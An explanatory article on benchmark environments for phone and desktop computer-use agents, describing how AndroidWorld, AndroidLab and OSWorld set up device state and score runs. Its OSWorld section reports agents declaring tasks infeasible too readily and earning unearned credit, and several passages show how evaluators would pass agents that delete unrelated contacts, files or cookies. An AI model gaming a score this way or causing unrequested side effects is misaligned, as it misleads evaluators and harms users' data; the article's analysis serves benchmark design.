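# Controlled test environments for phone and computer-use agents: reproducibility, task variation and realism

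## What is a controlled test environment, and why do computer-use agents need one?

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates software through the same interface a person uses, reading the screen and issuing taps, clicks, keystrokes or short pieces of code. Developers build these agents for phones, desktops and web browsers, and compare them on benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with an agreed way of scoring. Some benchmarks run inside a controlled test environment, which consists of a real operating system in an emulator or virtual machine (software that imitates a phone or computer), a procedure that puts the system into a chosen state before the agent starts, and a program that inspects the result afterwards. The main examples below are AndroidWorld, for phones, and OSWorld, for desktops, which both appeared in 2024.

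### One task from start to finish

*AndroidWorld* (Rawles, Clinckemaillie and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who wants to text Jane to confirm "I'll be there". The agent receives that instruction with a screenshot of the phone and an accessibility tree, a structured description of the on-screen buttons, text fields and labels that Android keeps for assistive software such as screen readers. It replies with one action, which can be to tap or long-press a point, type, scroll, go back, go to the home screen, open an app or wait. The emulator carries out the action, the agent gets a new screenshot and tree, and the loop repeats.

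The run ends when the agent reports that the task is complete or impossible, or when it reaches its step limit, which Rawles and colleagues typically set at twice the number of steps a human annotator needed. The harness is the software around the model that supplies the prompts, screenshots, tools and step limit. The evaluator, a piece of task-specific code, scores the run regardless of what the agent reported, by checking the phone's message database for a text to the right number with the right content.

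Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *OSWorld*, describe the same loop on a desktop as a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of a series of decisions taken on incomplete information. It has five components:

- The states are the possible conditions of the whole machine, including files and settings that no window currently shows.
- The observations are what reaches the agent: the instruction, plus a screenshot, an accessibility tree or both.
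- The actions are everything the agent can do with mouse and keyboard, along with special actions for waiting, declaring the task done and declaring it infeasible.
- The transition function takes a state and an action and gives the next state.
- The reward function gives a number between 0 and 1. In OSWorld the final step earns 1 for success, a fraction for partial success, and credit for correctly recognising an impossible task. Everything else earns 0.

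The environment is partially observable, so the agent has to work from observations that may not match the underlying state. For example, a message bubble may appear on the screen while the database row behind it records that sending failed. The evaluator can read the state directly.

### Matching steps or checking outcomes

Many earlier tests used recordings instead of a running phone. Researchers recorded people performing tasks and stored every screenshot with the action that followed it. The agent then saw the screenshots one by one, and its score was the share of steps at which it proposed the same action as the person. This kind of test takes few resources to run, and anyone can repeat it exactly.

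Grading an agent against a recorded demonstration also assumes that there is one right way to do each task. *MobiBench* (2025) reports an average of 2.95 valid actions at each step of a mobile task. If the task is to message Jane and the demonstrator opened the messaging app, an agent that starts from the contacts app is marked wrong on its first tap.

*LlamaTouch* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) measured the size of this problem. Four agents attempted 496 tasks on running Android devices, and the attempts were assessed both by people and by the automatic rules. People found 121 successes. Strict step matching counted none of these as successes, and a looser rule, which allows extra steps as long as the demonstrated sequence appears in order, counted one. Strict matching still matched the human judgements about 94% of the time, because these agents failed most tasks and the rule marked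 every attempt as a failure, so its accuracy will fall as agents improve.

An agent can complete the same task in more than one way. Searching for "Excel" or "Microsoft Excel" leads to the same app, and three filters on a travel site can be applied in any order. To allow for this, Zhang and colleagues checked whether a run passed through a few essential screens or system states. This method identified about 79% of the successful runs.

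Agents tested on recorded screenshots also can't recover from mistakes. An agent that opens the wrong conversation on a real phone can go back, but a recording shows the demonstrator's next screen whatever the agent does. *UItron* (2025) reports that the same models consistently scored higher on running apps than on recordings, and gives this inability to recover as the likely explanation. The recordings also contain errors. *GUI-Libra* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) puts the rate of errors in action types and coordinates at roughly 20% in AndroidControl, a widely used set of phone demonstrations. *AndroidControl-Curated* (2025) found that wrong labels were the dataset's most common defect, and also found vague instructions and steps with several valid answers.

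Yang and colleagues also worked out when a step score says anything about finishing the task. Let M be the probability that the agent picks the demonstrated action on a recorded screen, and η the probability that it picks a different action that is also valid. Let H be the maximum number of steps, and C a measure of how far the screens the agent reaches by itself depart from the recorded ones. The probability J of completing the task then satisfies

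J ≥ 1 − H × C × (1 − M − η).

The bracketed term is the chance of an invalid action. The result assumes that every failed run contains at least one such action, and that the agent never reaches a kind of screen that the recordings lack. In a ten-step task with no drift (C = 1), consider an agent that matches the demonstrator 90% of the time. If all the actions that don't match are valid alternatives, the formula guarantees success. If half of them are valid, it guarantees a success rate of at least 50%, and if none are, it guarantees nothing. The step score is 90% in all three cases, and the recording contains no information about η.

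Step matching is still good enough for quick progress checks during training. Across successive training versions of their own models, Yang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.76 between step scores on recordings and completed tasks in AndroidWorld. Richer recordings also help. *ElderBench* (2026) merges several demonstrations of each task into a graph, so an agent can take any recorded route to the end, though it still can't take an unrecorded one.

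A state-based check inspects files, databases or settings after the run instead of comparing steps, so any route to the right end state passes. However, it reveals little about the route. An agent that texts two strangers before it texts Jane would pass an evaluator that checks only for the message to Jane. *How GUI Agents Fail* (2026) criticises final-success scores for showing whether an agent completed a task but not how reliably it did so.

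### The trouble with real phones and live websites

Checking outcomes requires software that actually runs. A live benchmark uses real websites or commercial apps, which their owners may change at any time. This makes runs hard to repeat, because between one run and the next a contact may reply, the app may update, or the service may ask for a new login. Two agents given the same instruction a week apart may therefore face different tasks. *ElderBench* lists account states, changing content and authentication restrictions as factors outside its control, and added a recorded test set for that reason.

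Scoring an agent on a commercial app is also harder, because the app usually keeps its official records on the company's servers. Testers cannot read those records, so they have to judge from the screen. Rawles and colleagues point out that human judging scales poorly and that language model judges are not fully reliable.

Outside a test environment, an agent's actions also have real consequences. Nobody can reliably unsend a text to the wrong person, and a benchmark may need thousands of runs, many of them by agents that fail. A virtual machine contains the damage. Xie and colleagues chose virtual machines partly for this isolation and partly for snapshots, which are stored copies of the whole machine that a tester can restore at will. A controlled environment matters even more for agents that learn by trial and error, because they have to make mistakes to improve.

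### Four properties of control

Researchers often call a benchmark "reproducible" without saying which of several properties they mean. Distinguishing four of them is useful because an environment can have one and lack another.

Runs have the same initial state when they begin with identical files, database rows, settings, open windows and clock time. If one agent's phone has one contact named Jane and another's has two, the second agent has a harder task.

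It is harder to ensure that the same action always gets the same response. The transition function in the formal description gives one next state for each state and action, but real operating systems only approximate this. Android runs in real time and does not pause while an agent chooses its next action. Toyama, Hamel and colleagues (2021) observe in *AndroidEnv* that an unexpectedly long delay can turn an intended tap into a long press. Screens also take time to change, so an agent that looks too early sees the old one. Restoring a snapshot fixes neither problem. A sandboxed environment, one that depends on no live outside service and that testers can reset exactly, removes variation caused by the network but not variation caused by timing.

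An evaluator is consistent if it gives the same verdict on the same end state. Code that reads a database row normally does this, but a human or a language model may not. A consistent evaluator can still be wrong. For example, one that accepts only the exact words "I'll be there" will always reject "I will be there", even though the two mean the same thing.

Controlled variation between runs depends on the other properties, though it looks like their opposite. Without variation, an agent could pass by replaying a memorised series of taps. A parameterised task is a template that the environment fills in with new names, dates or amounts for each run. A seed is a number that fixes the random choice of these values so that others can reproduce it. Live websites vary a great deal, but the tester can't choose or reproduce that variation.

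Even in a controlled environment, an agent may not behave the same way twice, because a language model can choose different actions on two identical screens. Controlling the environment only ensures that the difference comes from the agent.

### Ecological validity

The easiest test environment to control is one unlike anything people use. Ecological validity, a term from psychology, is the degree to which a test resembles real use closely enough for its results to carry over. For computer-use agents, it helps to split ecological validity into five parts.

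| Part | In real use | In a test that departs from it |
|---|---|---|
| Apps | Commercial apps with logins, adverts and frequent updates | Fixed versions of apps that need no account |
| Stored data | Years of messages, duplicate contacts, abandoned drafts | A few entries written by a script |
| Changes during the task | Incoming replies, notifications, lost connections | Nothing moves unless the agent acts |
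| Choice of tasks | Whatever people ask for, often vaguely | Whatever a program can readily check |
| Consequences of error | The wrong person has read the message | A reset wipes out the mistake |

A test can be realistic in one respect and unrealistic in another. A live benchmark run from newly created accounts has real apps but almost no stored data. AndroidWorld uses working apps, but only those that need no login and can keep their data on the device. This narrows the range of apps but makes the starting state and the verdict easier to control. Resemblance is also only half of the definition. The other half is whether a particular departure changes the results, which has to be measured, and some departures may hardly matter.

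### Forerunners

Control and realism have been in conflict since the field began. In *World of Bits*, Shi, Karpathy and colleagues (2017) wanted web tasks to stay reproducible even though websites change. Crowdworkers wrote questions and demonstrated how to answer them on real sites, and the researchers stored the network traffic to build an offline approximation of each site. A member of the ChatGPT agent development team later told an interviewer that OpenAI had used the codename "World of Bits 2" for the agent's computer-use part, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s new agent moves its 2017 vision for AI closer to reality*.

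The same project produced MiniWoB, a collection of small synthetic web pages. *Reinforcement Learning on Web Interfaces Using Workflow-Guided Exploration* (Liu, Guu and colleagues, 2018) extended it into MiniWoB++, which added layouts that change at random, more varied language and longer tasks, and scored each run only as a success or a failure at the end. The additions exposed weaknesses in a baseline agent that had learned from demonstrations and then by trial and error. It succeeded 98% of the time when it had to tick up to six checkboxes, but never when it had to tick between five and twelve. Researchers had nearly complete control over MiniWoB++ because they had written every page, but the pages measured 160 by 210 pixels and contained no app that anyone used.

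AndroidEnv moved to a real operating system in 2021. It offered over 100 tasks in roughly 30 apps, many of them games such as 2048 and solitaire, and could take its rewards from signals such as the apps' log messages. Rawles and colleagues point out that someone had to modify an app's source code to make it log the right events. That suits a game with a clear score but rules out any app whose code is unavailable.

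The environments of 2024 did not modify the apps. They read what the apps and the operating system had stored, which made it possible to score tasks in ordinary software automatically, though not on every platform. Benchmarks for iPhones came later, and *Online Dense Reinforcement Learning with Planning-Grounding Agent for UI Navigation* (2026) describes two of them, UINavBench and iOSWorld, as relying on vision-language models to judge success.

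## How does AndroidWorld set up and check the state of a phone?

AndroidWorld uses the same device, operating system and app versions for every task. Just before the agent starts, it runs code specific to the task to set up everything else, such as the messages, files and calendar entries the task needs. Each task also has its own code for checking the result and cleaning up afterwards.

### What stays the same for every task

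The phone is an emulated Pixel 6 running Android 13. It needs 2 GB of memory and 8 GB of disk space, so it can run on a laptop. System apps such as Settings and Contacts come with Android, so fixing the Android version also fixes the versions of these apps. Rawles and colleagues install a specific version of each of the other apps from F-Droid, a catalogue of open-source Android software. If an app updated between tests, a button could move or the app could store its data differently, and the task or the check might no longer work as intended.

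At the start of each task, AndroidWorld sets the phone's clock to 15 October 2023 at 15:34 UTC. Many tasks depend on the date, such as creating a calendar event for "tomorrow" or counting the sports activities the user did "this week". Because the starting date is always the same, "tomorrow" is always Monday 16 October, so the evaluator can look for an event on that date and every agent opens the calendar on the same page.

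The exact device seems to matter less, though Rawles and colleagues tried only one agent on another device. On a Pixel 5 with Android 12, that agent completed 28.4% of the tasks, which was within the range of its scores on the standard phone with different random parameters.

The timing of a run can still vary when these layers are fixed. AndroidWorld partly addresses this with an optional wait that uses rules of thumb to estimate when the elements on the screen have stopped changing.

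### The Android Debug Bridge

The Android Debug Bridge, or adb, is a tool that lets a computer send commands to a phone or emulator. Developers use it to copy files, change settings, start apps and simulate taps. AndroidWorld uses it to prepare the phone, carry out the agent's actions and inspect the phone afterwards.

This works because the apps keep their records on the phone. Many use SQLite, which stores a database in an ordinary file. When someone saves an expense in Pro Expense, the app adds a row to a table. AndroidWorld can add the same kind of row directly, and the app will list it like any other expense. After the run, the evaluator can query the table to see which rows were added or deleted.

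Rawles and colleagues give two main reasons for checking stored data. It changes less often than the look of a screen, so the checks keep working for longer. The code is also easy to reuse, because apps with little else in common store things in similar ways. For example, the same file-checking function works for the file manager, the note-taking app and the media player. For 75 of the 116 tasks in the paper's list, AndroidWorld uses a database query, a file check or both to decide whether the agent succeeded.

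Android normally blocks other software from opening an app's private folder. Opening it through adb requires administrator rights, known as root access, which the emulator allows but most phones in everyday use do not. Favreau, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?*, ran most of the tasks on cloud emulators and needed a version of the setup code that works without root access. They used the standard emulator for tasks involving text messages, the camera or accessibility hints, which the cloud emulators couldn't support, and physical Pixel 7 phones for tasks that needed an adjustable clock or real Bluetooth. The official evaluator scored all the runs.

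Writing test data straight into an app's database can also fail if the app hasn't created its tables yet. Midscene's *AndroidWorld Benchmark Report*, which describes a test of the company's own automation software, lists this among the faults that made runs unreliable. Midscene added a wait for Pro Expense to finish creating its tables, which affected all nine of the app's tasks. Without such a wait, an agent could fail a task because its test data was never added.

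Stored values can also be more precise than what the screen shows. The task of setting screen brightness to maximum requires a stored value of 255. *ScopeAct* (2026) reports that the Settings app displays 100% for every value from 249 to 255, so an agent can see 100% on the screen and still fail. *ScopeAct* corrected this check and others that rejected valid results, across five task templates. The corrections changed between 0 and 12 of the 348 verdicts for each agent, or at most about 3%.

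### Sending a text message

The paper uses a task called SendSms to show how the parts fit together. The task is a small program with separate functions for choosing the details, preparing the phone, checking the result and cleaning up. A run goes through five steps:

1. AndroidWorld draws a random phone number and a random message, and inserts them into the template "Send a text message using Simple SMS Messenger to {number} with message: {message}". The seed determines the draw.
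2. The setup function clears the phone's SMS database, so that no old message can satisfy the check.
3. The agent receives the instruction and operates the phone, with a limit of 12 steps for this task.
4. The evaluator retrieves the messages from the database and looks for one with the right number and the right text. It returns 1 if it finds one and 0 if it doesn't.
5. The cleanup function clears the database again. Otherwise, a later task that asks for a reply to the most recent message could start with the wrong message at the top of the inbox.

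The SendSms template specifies a phone number and an exact text, so checking for a matching row in the database gives a dependable verdict. But the task doesn't test whether an agent can work out what a user means by an ordinary request like "Text Jane that I'll be there", which leaves open which Jane to text and how to word the message.

The evaluator checks only for a matching message, so an agent could also delete a contact or switch off the Wi-Fi and still receive full credit. The cleanup function would then erase any unwanted texts along with the correct one.

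Some other checks are stricter. One task asks for a playlist in the media player VLC, with certain files in a certain order. The evaluator compares the whole playlist with the requested list, so an extra file causes a failure. However, it checks only the playlist, so it would not detect damage elsewhere on the phone.

Both the agent and the emulator can fail. Ecosyste.ms' *google-research/android_world issues and pull requests*, a listing of bug reports and proposed code changes, includes an addition to the SMS evaluator that detects a screen stuck on "sending", which its description attributes to an emulator failure of unknown cause. The simple database query described in the paper is therefore only the core of the check.

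### Files and partial credit

File tasks follow the same pattern. In one, the agent has to delete a named file from a named folder. The setup function creates that file along with several others that should stay, which Rawles and colleagues call "noise" files. With these in the folder, the agent has to find the right file instead of deleting the only one there.

Afterwards, the evaluator confirms that the named file no longer exists. The paper's summary of the code shows no other check. With only this check, an agent that emptied the folder would pass, even though it was meant to leave the other files alone.

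Because each task has its own setup and its own check, AndroidWorld can join two tasks into a composite one. For example, an agent may have to create a note in the app Markor and then send its contents to a phone number by text message. The score is the average of two results:

score = (note exists with the right text + message exists with the right number and text) / 2

Each term is 1 or 0. An agent that saves the note correctly but texts the wrong number scores 0.5. Rawles and colleagues argue that partial credit helps developers improve agents gradually, because it distinguishes an agent that completed half of the task from one that achieved nothing. The formula doesn't check whether the agent shared the note, so an agent that typed out the message instead would also score 1.

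### Questions about what is on the phone

In 25 of the 116 tasks, the agent has to answer a question, such as how many to-do items a folder contains or when the user next meets a particular person. These tasks should not change anything on the phone, so the evaluator checks the agent's reply.

Rawles and colleagues fill in a structured definition for each question instead of writing a separate program. The definition contains the wording of the question, the records that determine the answer, the rules for other records, the expected answer and the values that may vary. One example is the question "What events do I have {date} in Simple Calendar Pro?" The possible values include the date 15 October 2023, a start time of 11:00am, a length of 30 minutes and the title "Data Dive". AndroidWorld adds this event to the calendar, so the right answer is "Data Dive".

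The question would be too easy if the calendar held only one event, so AndroidWorld also adds random events as distractors. If one of these, called "Team lunch", also fell on 15 October, the right answer would be both titles. The expected answer would still be only "Data Dive", so an agent that read the calendar correctly would fail.

An exclusion condition prevents this by ruling out any random record that meets it. In this example, it rules out any distractor that starts on the date in the question. Distractors can still fall on every other day, which leaves the agent something to search through. Other questions need other conditions. If a question asks for the number of runs this week, a random run last week or a bicycle ride this week is harmless, but another run this week would change the answer.

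AndroidWorld computes the expected answer from the records it has just written, using one of three functions. "Identity" copies a value such as a title, "count" counts the matching records, and "sum" adds up values such as distances. The evaluator then compares this answer with the agent's reply as text, so a reply with the right information could fail because of its phrasing. To reduce this risk, the questions specify a format, such as titles only, separated by commas, or a distance in metres as a single integer.

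Exclusion conditions prevent clashes in the data, but the question itself can still be ambiguous. The question in one template is about the user's first event after a certain time, and it isn't obvious whether an event starting at exactly that time counts. Midscene found that models interpreted "after" differently and changed the check to use an event one minute past the boundary.

The structured definitions also make new questions quicker to produce. Rawles and colleagues had a language model draft some definitions and found missing fields, invented fields and vague questions. More complex definitions had more errors. A person had to review every draft, but correcting one could still take less time than writing a task from scratch.

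### When the evaluator has to read the screen

Some results leave no convenient record in a file or database. For example, one task tells the agent to enter a new contact's details without saving them, and another to set a timer without starting it. In these cases, the evaluator reads the elements on the screen at the end of the run and checks them for the right values. The paper's task list gives this method for seven tasks, including two with the stopwatch and three small puzzles in the web browser.

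Checks that read the screen depend on where the agent stops. If the agent fills in the contact form correctly and then returns to the home screen, the evaluator has no form to read. These checks also depend on how the app displays its state. The code changes listed by Ecosyste.ms include a looser check for the stopwatch, because the same state could appear on the screen in more than one way.

The browser puzzles show the word "Success!" when the agent solves them, and the evaluator looks for it in the accessibility tree. The tree could be out of date, so Midscene made the evaluator try again if it didn't find the word at first. A database query avoids most of these problems, so AndroidWorld reads the screen only where inspecting stored state is impractical.

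### The choice of apps and tasks

AndroidWorld includes only apps that work without a login and store their data on the device, so that adb can access their records.

Within those limits, Rawles and colleagues looked for apps that resemble what people use. They studied the popular categories in app stores, concentrating on productivity, communication and multimedia, and mostly chose apps with more than a million downloads. They also accepted less popular apps with typical interfaces, such as Simple Calendar Pro, which looks and works much like Google Calendar.

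AndroidWorld has 116 tasks in 20 apps. Roughly half of the tasks use the calendar, Settings, Markor or a recipe manager called Broccoli, while only one uses the drawing app. Step limits range from 10, for tasks such as turning off Bluetooth, to 120 for saving a route on a map. *MAPLE* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives an average of 14.3 steps per task, compared with 27.8 in MobileWorld, a harder suite that includes more work across several apps.

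AndroidWorld also includes a separate suite of 92 web tasks from MiniWoB++, adapted to run on a phone. Rawles and colleagues left out tasks that didn't display properly, didn't suit a touchscreen or required reactions too fast for an emulator. They completed each remaining task by hand to confirm that it was possible.

### Testing the tasks on people

During development, six volunteers with programming experience split the 116 tasks equally and tried them out. They rated the difficulty, estimated the number of steps and reported anything that didn't work. Rawles and colleagues found and fixed more than 30 bugs as a result.

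A volunteer who tries a task by hand can find problems only in the version they happen to see, but random parameters can produce millions of versions. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) points out that AndroidWorld has no automated way to check in advance that every version is possible, coherent and not trivially easy. One problem that got through was that generated text could run off the edge of an image. After a user reported it, the maintainers changed the code to account for the text's size.

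Rawles and colleagues also had two software engineers attempt the tasks on an emulator, with one try at each. The engineers succeeded 80% of the time. Most of their errors came from misreading the task or from small slips, such as entering the wrong file extension, which the exact marking rules counted as failures. In other cases, they couldn't find their way around an unfamiliar app. Someone who used these apps every day would probably do better.

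The best agent in the original AndroidWorld paper completed 30.6% of the tasks. Favreau and colleagues report that on 9 November 2026 the public leaderboard listed five systems at 100%, each with a self-reported score from a single trial. Their own system averaged 98.0% over three sets of parameters that they had not used during development.

### Changes to the code since 2024

The basic design has not changed. A copy of the project's README at Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, still describes 116 tasks in 20 apps on a Pixel 6 with Android 13. However, the developers revised the step limits on 18 November 2024, so earlier scores may reflect different limits.

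In June 2025 the developers added experimental support for Docker, a system that packages software together with everything it needs to run. This makes installation simpler, but according to the README, nobody has tested it extensively. *AndroidFlux* (2026) reports scores for several models in both an ordinary emulator and Docker. Some models scored higher in the emulator and others in Docker. Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B completed 56 tasks in the emulator and 27 in Docker, while the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B completed 56 and 63. Chance could explain the smaller gap but probably not the larger one, so it isn't safe to treat the two setups as equivalent.

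Other changes fixed faults in setup and cleanup. The stopwatch, for example, used to keep its reading from one task to the next. AndroidWorld risks such faults because it prepares the phone one item at a time. The launch command in the README turns off the emulator's snapshots, so returning the phone to its starting condition depends on the setup and cleanup code. Anything the code overlooks can carry over into the next task.

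*ColorAgent* (2025) describes an example of this. When its developers ran many tasks on the same emulator, the camera app could stay in photo or video mode from an earlier run, so an agent told to take a photo might start in the wrong mode. The developers therefore reset the camera and five other apps before every task that used them.

### AndroidLab and ready-made phones

*AndroidLab* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) instead supplies complete device images, which are stored copies of an emulated phone, including its apps, settings and usage history. The benchmark has 138 tasks across nine apps. The agent must do something in 93 of the tasks and answer a question in the other 45. All the apps work offline, and adb sets the time and a simulated location at the start of each test.

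A device image preserves details that the setup code overlooks, such as the camera mode, and its contents stay the same from run to run. Xu and colleagues used the apps in advance to make sure each question had one definite answer, whereas AndroidWorld calculates a new answer whenever it draws new data.

AndroidLab also checks most tasks differently, by dividing each one into sub-goals and looking for screen elements that show when the agent has reached them. The agent succeeds only if it completes every sub-goal. The evaluator records each sub-goal during the run, since the final screen may no longer show the evidence. Xu and colleagues argue that relying on stored state restricts a benchmark to tasks whose results the device records, while screens can show the outcome of nearly any task.

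This wider coverage makes AndroidLab depend more on reading screens correctly. *ColorAgent* reports having to fix how AndroidLab extracted information from the clock, along with faults in reading the storage, brightness and notification settings. For questions, AndroidLab uses a language model to compare the agent's reply with the standard answer. This avoids a problem with AndroidWorld's text matching, which can fail a correct reply because of its wording, but it makes the verdicts less consistent.

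## How does OSWorld set up and check the state of a desktop?

OSWorld combines two setup methods that the phone benchmarks use separately. It starts from a stored copy of a whole machine, as AndroidLab does, and then runs task-specific code to add files and open apps, as AndroidWorld does. After the agent finishes, more task-specific code collects evidence from the machine and scores it.

### A shared snapshot and a few commands

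The snapshot contains Ubuntu 22.04, a version of Linux, and eight main apps: the Chrome browser, the email program Thunderbird, the media player VLC, the code editor VS Code, the image editor GIMP, and the LibreOffice programs for spreadsheets, documents and presentations. Restoring the snapshot restores the same version of each app, such as LibreOffice 7.3.7.2 in the original release. OSWorld's *Server setup* guide also calls for the same username and password on every machine, and for a background service that starts with the system. The service lets a program on the host, the computer that runs the virtual machine, send commands to the virtual machine and collect files from it.

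Xie and colleagues prepare each task in three stages:

1. OSWorld starts the virtual machine and returns it to the snapshot.
2. It downloads any files the task needs to the host and copies them into the virtual machine.
3. It runs any further commands, which can open files or browser tabs, resize windows or turn to the fifth slide of a presentation.

Xie and colleagues decided against storing a complete snapshot for every task, because each one would contain a lot of irrelevant hardware data and take up gigabytes. The benchmark has 302 initial states, so even at two gigabytes each, the snapshots would fill about 600 gigabytes. A list of setup commands is a few lines of text that anyone can read and correct. Older task files, such as the copies hosted by Hugging Face, still name a snapshot for a particular app, such as "gimp" or "chrome". OSWorld's documentation now marks that field as deprecated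 and recommends setup commands instead.

OSWorld's setup commands download the files and open the apps again for each run, so a dead link or a slow-opening app could change the initial state. A snapshot taken after setup would instead restore every window exactly as it was.

### Starting in the middle of work

Xie and colleagues start many tasks with a document or web page already open, because people often want help in the middle of something. In one task, the user has drafted an email to people who haven't paid their tuition fees, and the agent has to find their addresses in a payment record and add them to the "To" field. In another, the user asks for a picture "where my cursor is located", so the initial state includes the cursor's position in the document.

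The arrangement of the screen can affect the score. Xie and colleagues took 28 tasks on which an agent using GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that could read images, succeeded about 51% of the time. They then moved or shrank the window, or covered the screen with irrelevant apps. Success fell to between 15% and 37%, depending on the disturbance, although the instructions and files were the same. Newer agents may cope better, but the result suggests that two runs with the same files can still differ in difficulty.

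### One spreadsheet task from setup to score

Each OSWorld task has a configuration file, which lists the instruction, the setup commands and the details of the check. The paper prints most of the file for a task in which the user wants to update a bookkeeping spreadsheet with recent transactions. The run goes as follows:

1. The setup commands put the spreadsheet and several images of receipts on the desktop, then open the spreadsheet.
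2. The agent reads the receipts and edits the spreadsheet. In the original experiments it had at most 15 steps.
3. OSWorld does some post-processing, which here starts by bringing the spreadsheet's window to the front.
4. Two getters, functions that fetch evidence, run next. One copies the edited spreadsheet out of the virtual machine, and the other downloads a correct version that the annotators prepared in advance.
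5. The evaluator, a function called "compare_table", compares the two spreadsheets. The rules in the configuration file tell it which cells to compare and allow approximate matches.

Post-processing is necessary because a desktop app can keep changes in memory until someone saves them, so the file on disk may still hold the old figures after the agent has filled in every cell. The printed configuration leaves out the later post-processing commands, but the Hugging Face copies show them in full for similar tasks. In a task about aligning text, OSWorld brings the document's window to the front, waits half a second and presses Ctrl+S. An agent that edits the document correctly but forgets to save it can therefore still pass.

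Post-processing can also do more than save a file. When the task is to increase a photo's contrast in GIMP, OSWorld opens the export window, types a new filename and presses Enter, pausing for up to five seconds between steps. The evaluator then compares the exported picture with the original. OSWorld's keystrokes, like the agent's, depend on the state of the screen. If the agent left a dialog box open, or the computer was too slow for the fixed pauses, the export could fail and the evaluator would have no picture to check.

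### Getters and evaluators

Separating the getters from the evaluators makes both easier to reuse. A getter that copies a file out of the virtual machine works for a spreadsheet or a photo, and an evaluator that compares tables can be used in many spreadsheet tasks. The tasks below rely on different kinds of evidence.

| Task | What the getters fetch | What the evaluator checks |
|---|---|---|
| Delete Amazon's cookies | Chrome's stored cookies | No Amazon cookies remain |
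| Add recipients to an unsent email | The accessibility tree, including the email window | The right addresses are in the "To" field |
| Increase a photo's contrast | The original and exported pictures | The contrast is higher and the picture is otherwise similar |
| Save a web page as a PDF | The agent's PDF and a new one made from the same page | The two PDFs match |

Some getters work only if OSWorld prepares the apps before the agent starts. For example, OSWorld launches Chrome with a debugging port, which lets other software inspect and control the browser. A second program makes that port available to the host. For VS Code, Xie and colleagues wrote an extension that reports the editor's internal settings. Thunderbird encrypts its account details, so they used a reverse-engineering tool to read them.

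A task may also have several correct results, so the configuration file can list more than one check and accept the run if any passes. In a task about formatting the text and title on a slide, the Hugging Face copy includes two correct versions of the presentation, and the agent's file needs to match only one. This covers only the alternatives the annotators thought of.

OSWorld's checks, like AndroidWorld's, can miss unwanted changes. For example, an agent that deleted every cookie in the browser would pass the Amazon task under the simplified code in the paper. Xie and colleagues acknowledge the problem but did not find an efficient way to detect side effects across a whole computer.

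### Checking answers against live web pages

Unlike AndroidWorld, OSWorld includes tasks that use live websites. Some of these tasks have answers that change over time, such as a paper's citation count. The getter for such a task therefore includes a crawler, a program that reads web pages automatically. The crawler looks up the current value when OSWorld scores the run, and the evaluator compares it with the agent's result.

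The task of saving a web page as a PDF works similarly. OSWorld opens an article on the blog of the AI researcher Lilian Weng, and the agent has to save it with no margins. At scoring time, a getter makes a new PDF from the same address to compare with the agent's. If Weng had corrected a sentence the week before, both PDFs would include the correction.

This keeps the expected answer up to date, but the pages can still differ between runs, as on any live benchmark. The crawler can also stop working if the website changes its layout or blocks automated visitors, and then a correct answer could be marked wrong. OSWorld's documentation labels this risk "low" for tasks on local slides, "medium" for the blog article, and "high" for pages that change often.

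Eight of OSWorld's 369 tasks require logging in to Google Drive, and the benchmark's instructions warn that Google's security checks may prevent their setup. The research group Epoch AI gives the benchmark's size as 361 tasks, which matches the total without those eight.

*OSWorld: Multimodal Computer Interaction Tasks* describes a version of the benchmark for Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, that runs in Docker rather than a full virtual machine. It supports 246 of the 369 tasks and by default leaves out those that need the internet during the run. It also leaves out the Chrome tasks, because its Docker setup doesn't yet include the browser, and the Thunderbird tasks, because invalid login details trigger error windows that distract the agent. Other tasks rely on system services or accessibility information that the Docker version doesn't provide. A score on this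 version therefore covers a narrower set of tasks than a score on the original.

### Impossible tasks

Thirty of the tasks are impossible. Xie and colleagues took them from real requests for features that the software had dropped or never had. To get credit, the agent has to declare the task infeasible by answering FAIL. There is no end state to inspect, so OSWorld scores these tasks from the agent's declaration alone, and the function listed for them in its code is empty.

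These tasks are useful because an assistant that invents a missing feature or keeps clicking forever would be frustrating to use, but they also reward agents that give up easily. An agent that answered FAIL to every task would score 30/369, or 8.1%. In the original experiments, 21 of the 26 combinations of model and input scored less than that, and the best scored 12.24%. The effect is largest for GIMP, where 10 of the 26 tasks are impossible, so the same strategy would score 38%.

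Xie and colleagues noticed that some agents, including one based on Google's Gemini-Pro, gave up too readily and so got undeserved credit on the impossible tasks. The agents' instructions already included a warning not to declare failure lightly. Giving up scores 0 on the other 339 tasks, so it becomes a worse strategy as agents improve.

### How a desktop differs from a phone

Many of AndroidWorld's apps share one database format, but desktop work is spread across spreadsheets, documents, presentations, images, videos, PDFs and settings files. Each format needs its own software to read it. The libraries OSWorld used for office files did not cover every property, so some evaluators read a file's underlying code directly.

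Two office files can also look the same on screen but differ inside. Someone could centre a heading with the alignment button or with spaces, but only the aligned heading would stay centred if the font changed. The annotators have to decide which differences matter for each request, which helps explain why the benchmark needs 134 evaluation functions for 369 tasks.

A desktop usually shows several windows at once, so the agent has to work out which one will receive its next keystroke, whereas on a phone one app normally fills the screen. OSWorld agents also have more ways to complete a task, because they can type commands in a terminal instead of clicking through menus. In one run, the user asked for a short section of a video and specified GIMP, but the agent used ffmpeg, a command-line tool. Checking only the finished video would not reveal which program made it.

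Unsaved work is the hardest part to inspect because it may exist only in a running app's memory. OSWorld can save a spreadsheet after the run without much harm, but it can't send the tuition email to check the recipients, because the user hasn't asked for it to be sent and sending it would change the result being evaluated. The evaluator instead reads the recipients from the accessibility tree while the email is still open.

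### The work behind 369 tasks

Nine computer science students, who all co-wrote the paper, spent more than three months building the benchmark. They found most of the tasks in forums, tutorials, videos and how-to websites, and used views and votes to judge which problems were common. They also adapted 84 tasks from earlier benchmarks. Few online sources described work across several apps, so the students invented many of the multi-app tasks themselves.

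The project took about 1,800 hours. The 268 tasks in a single app took 650 hours, or about 2.4 hours each, while the 101 tasks across several apps took 750 hours, or about 7.4 hours each. Checking took the remaining 400 hours. Setup took roughly one hour per task, and writing and testing the evaluator took roughly two.

For each task, two students who had not written it attempted it, looking for unclear instructions, crashes and wrong evaluation results. The team went through four rounds of checks and corrections. Other students, who had basic computer skills but had not seen the tasks or the software before, then completed 72.36% of the tasks, with a median time of just under two minutes.

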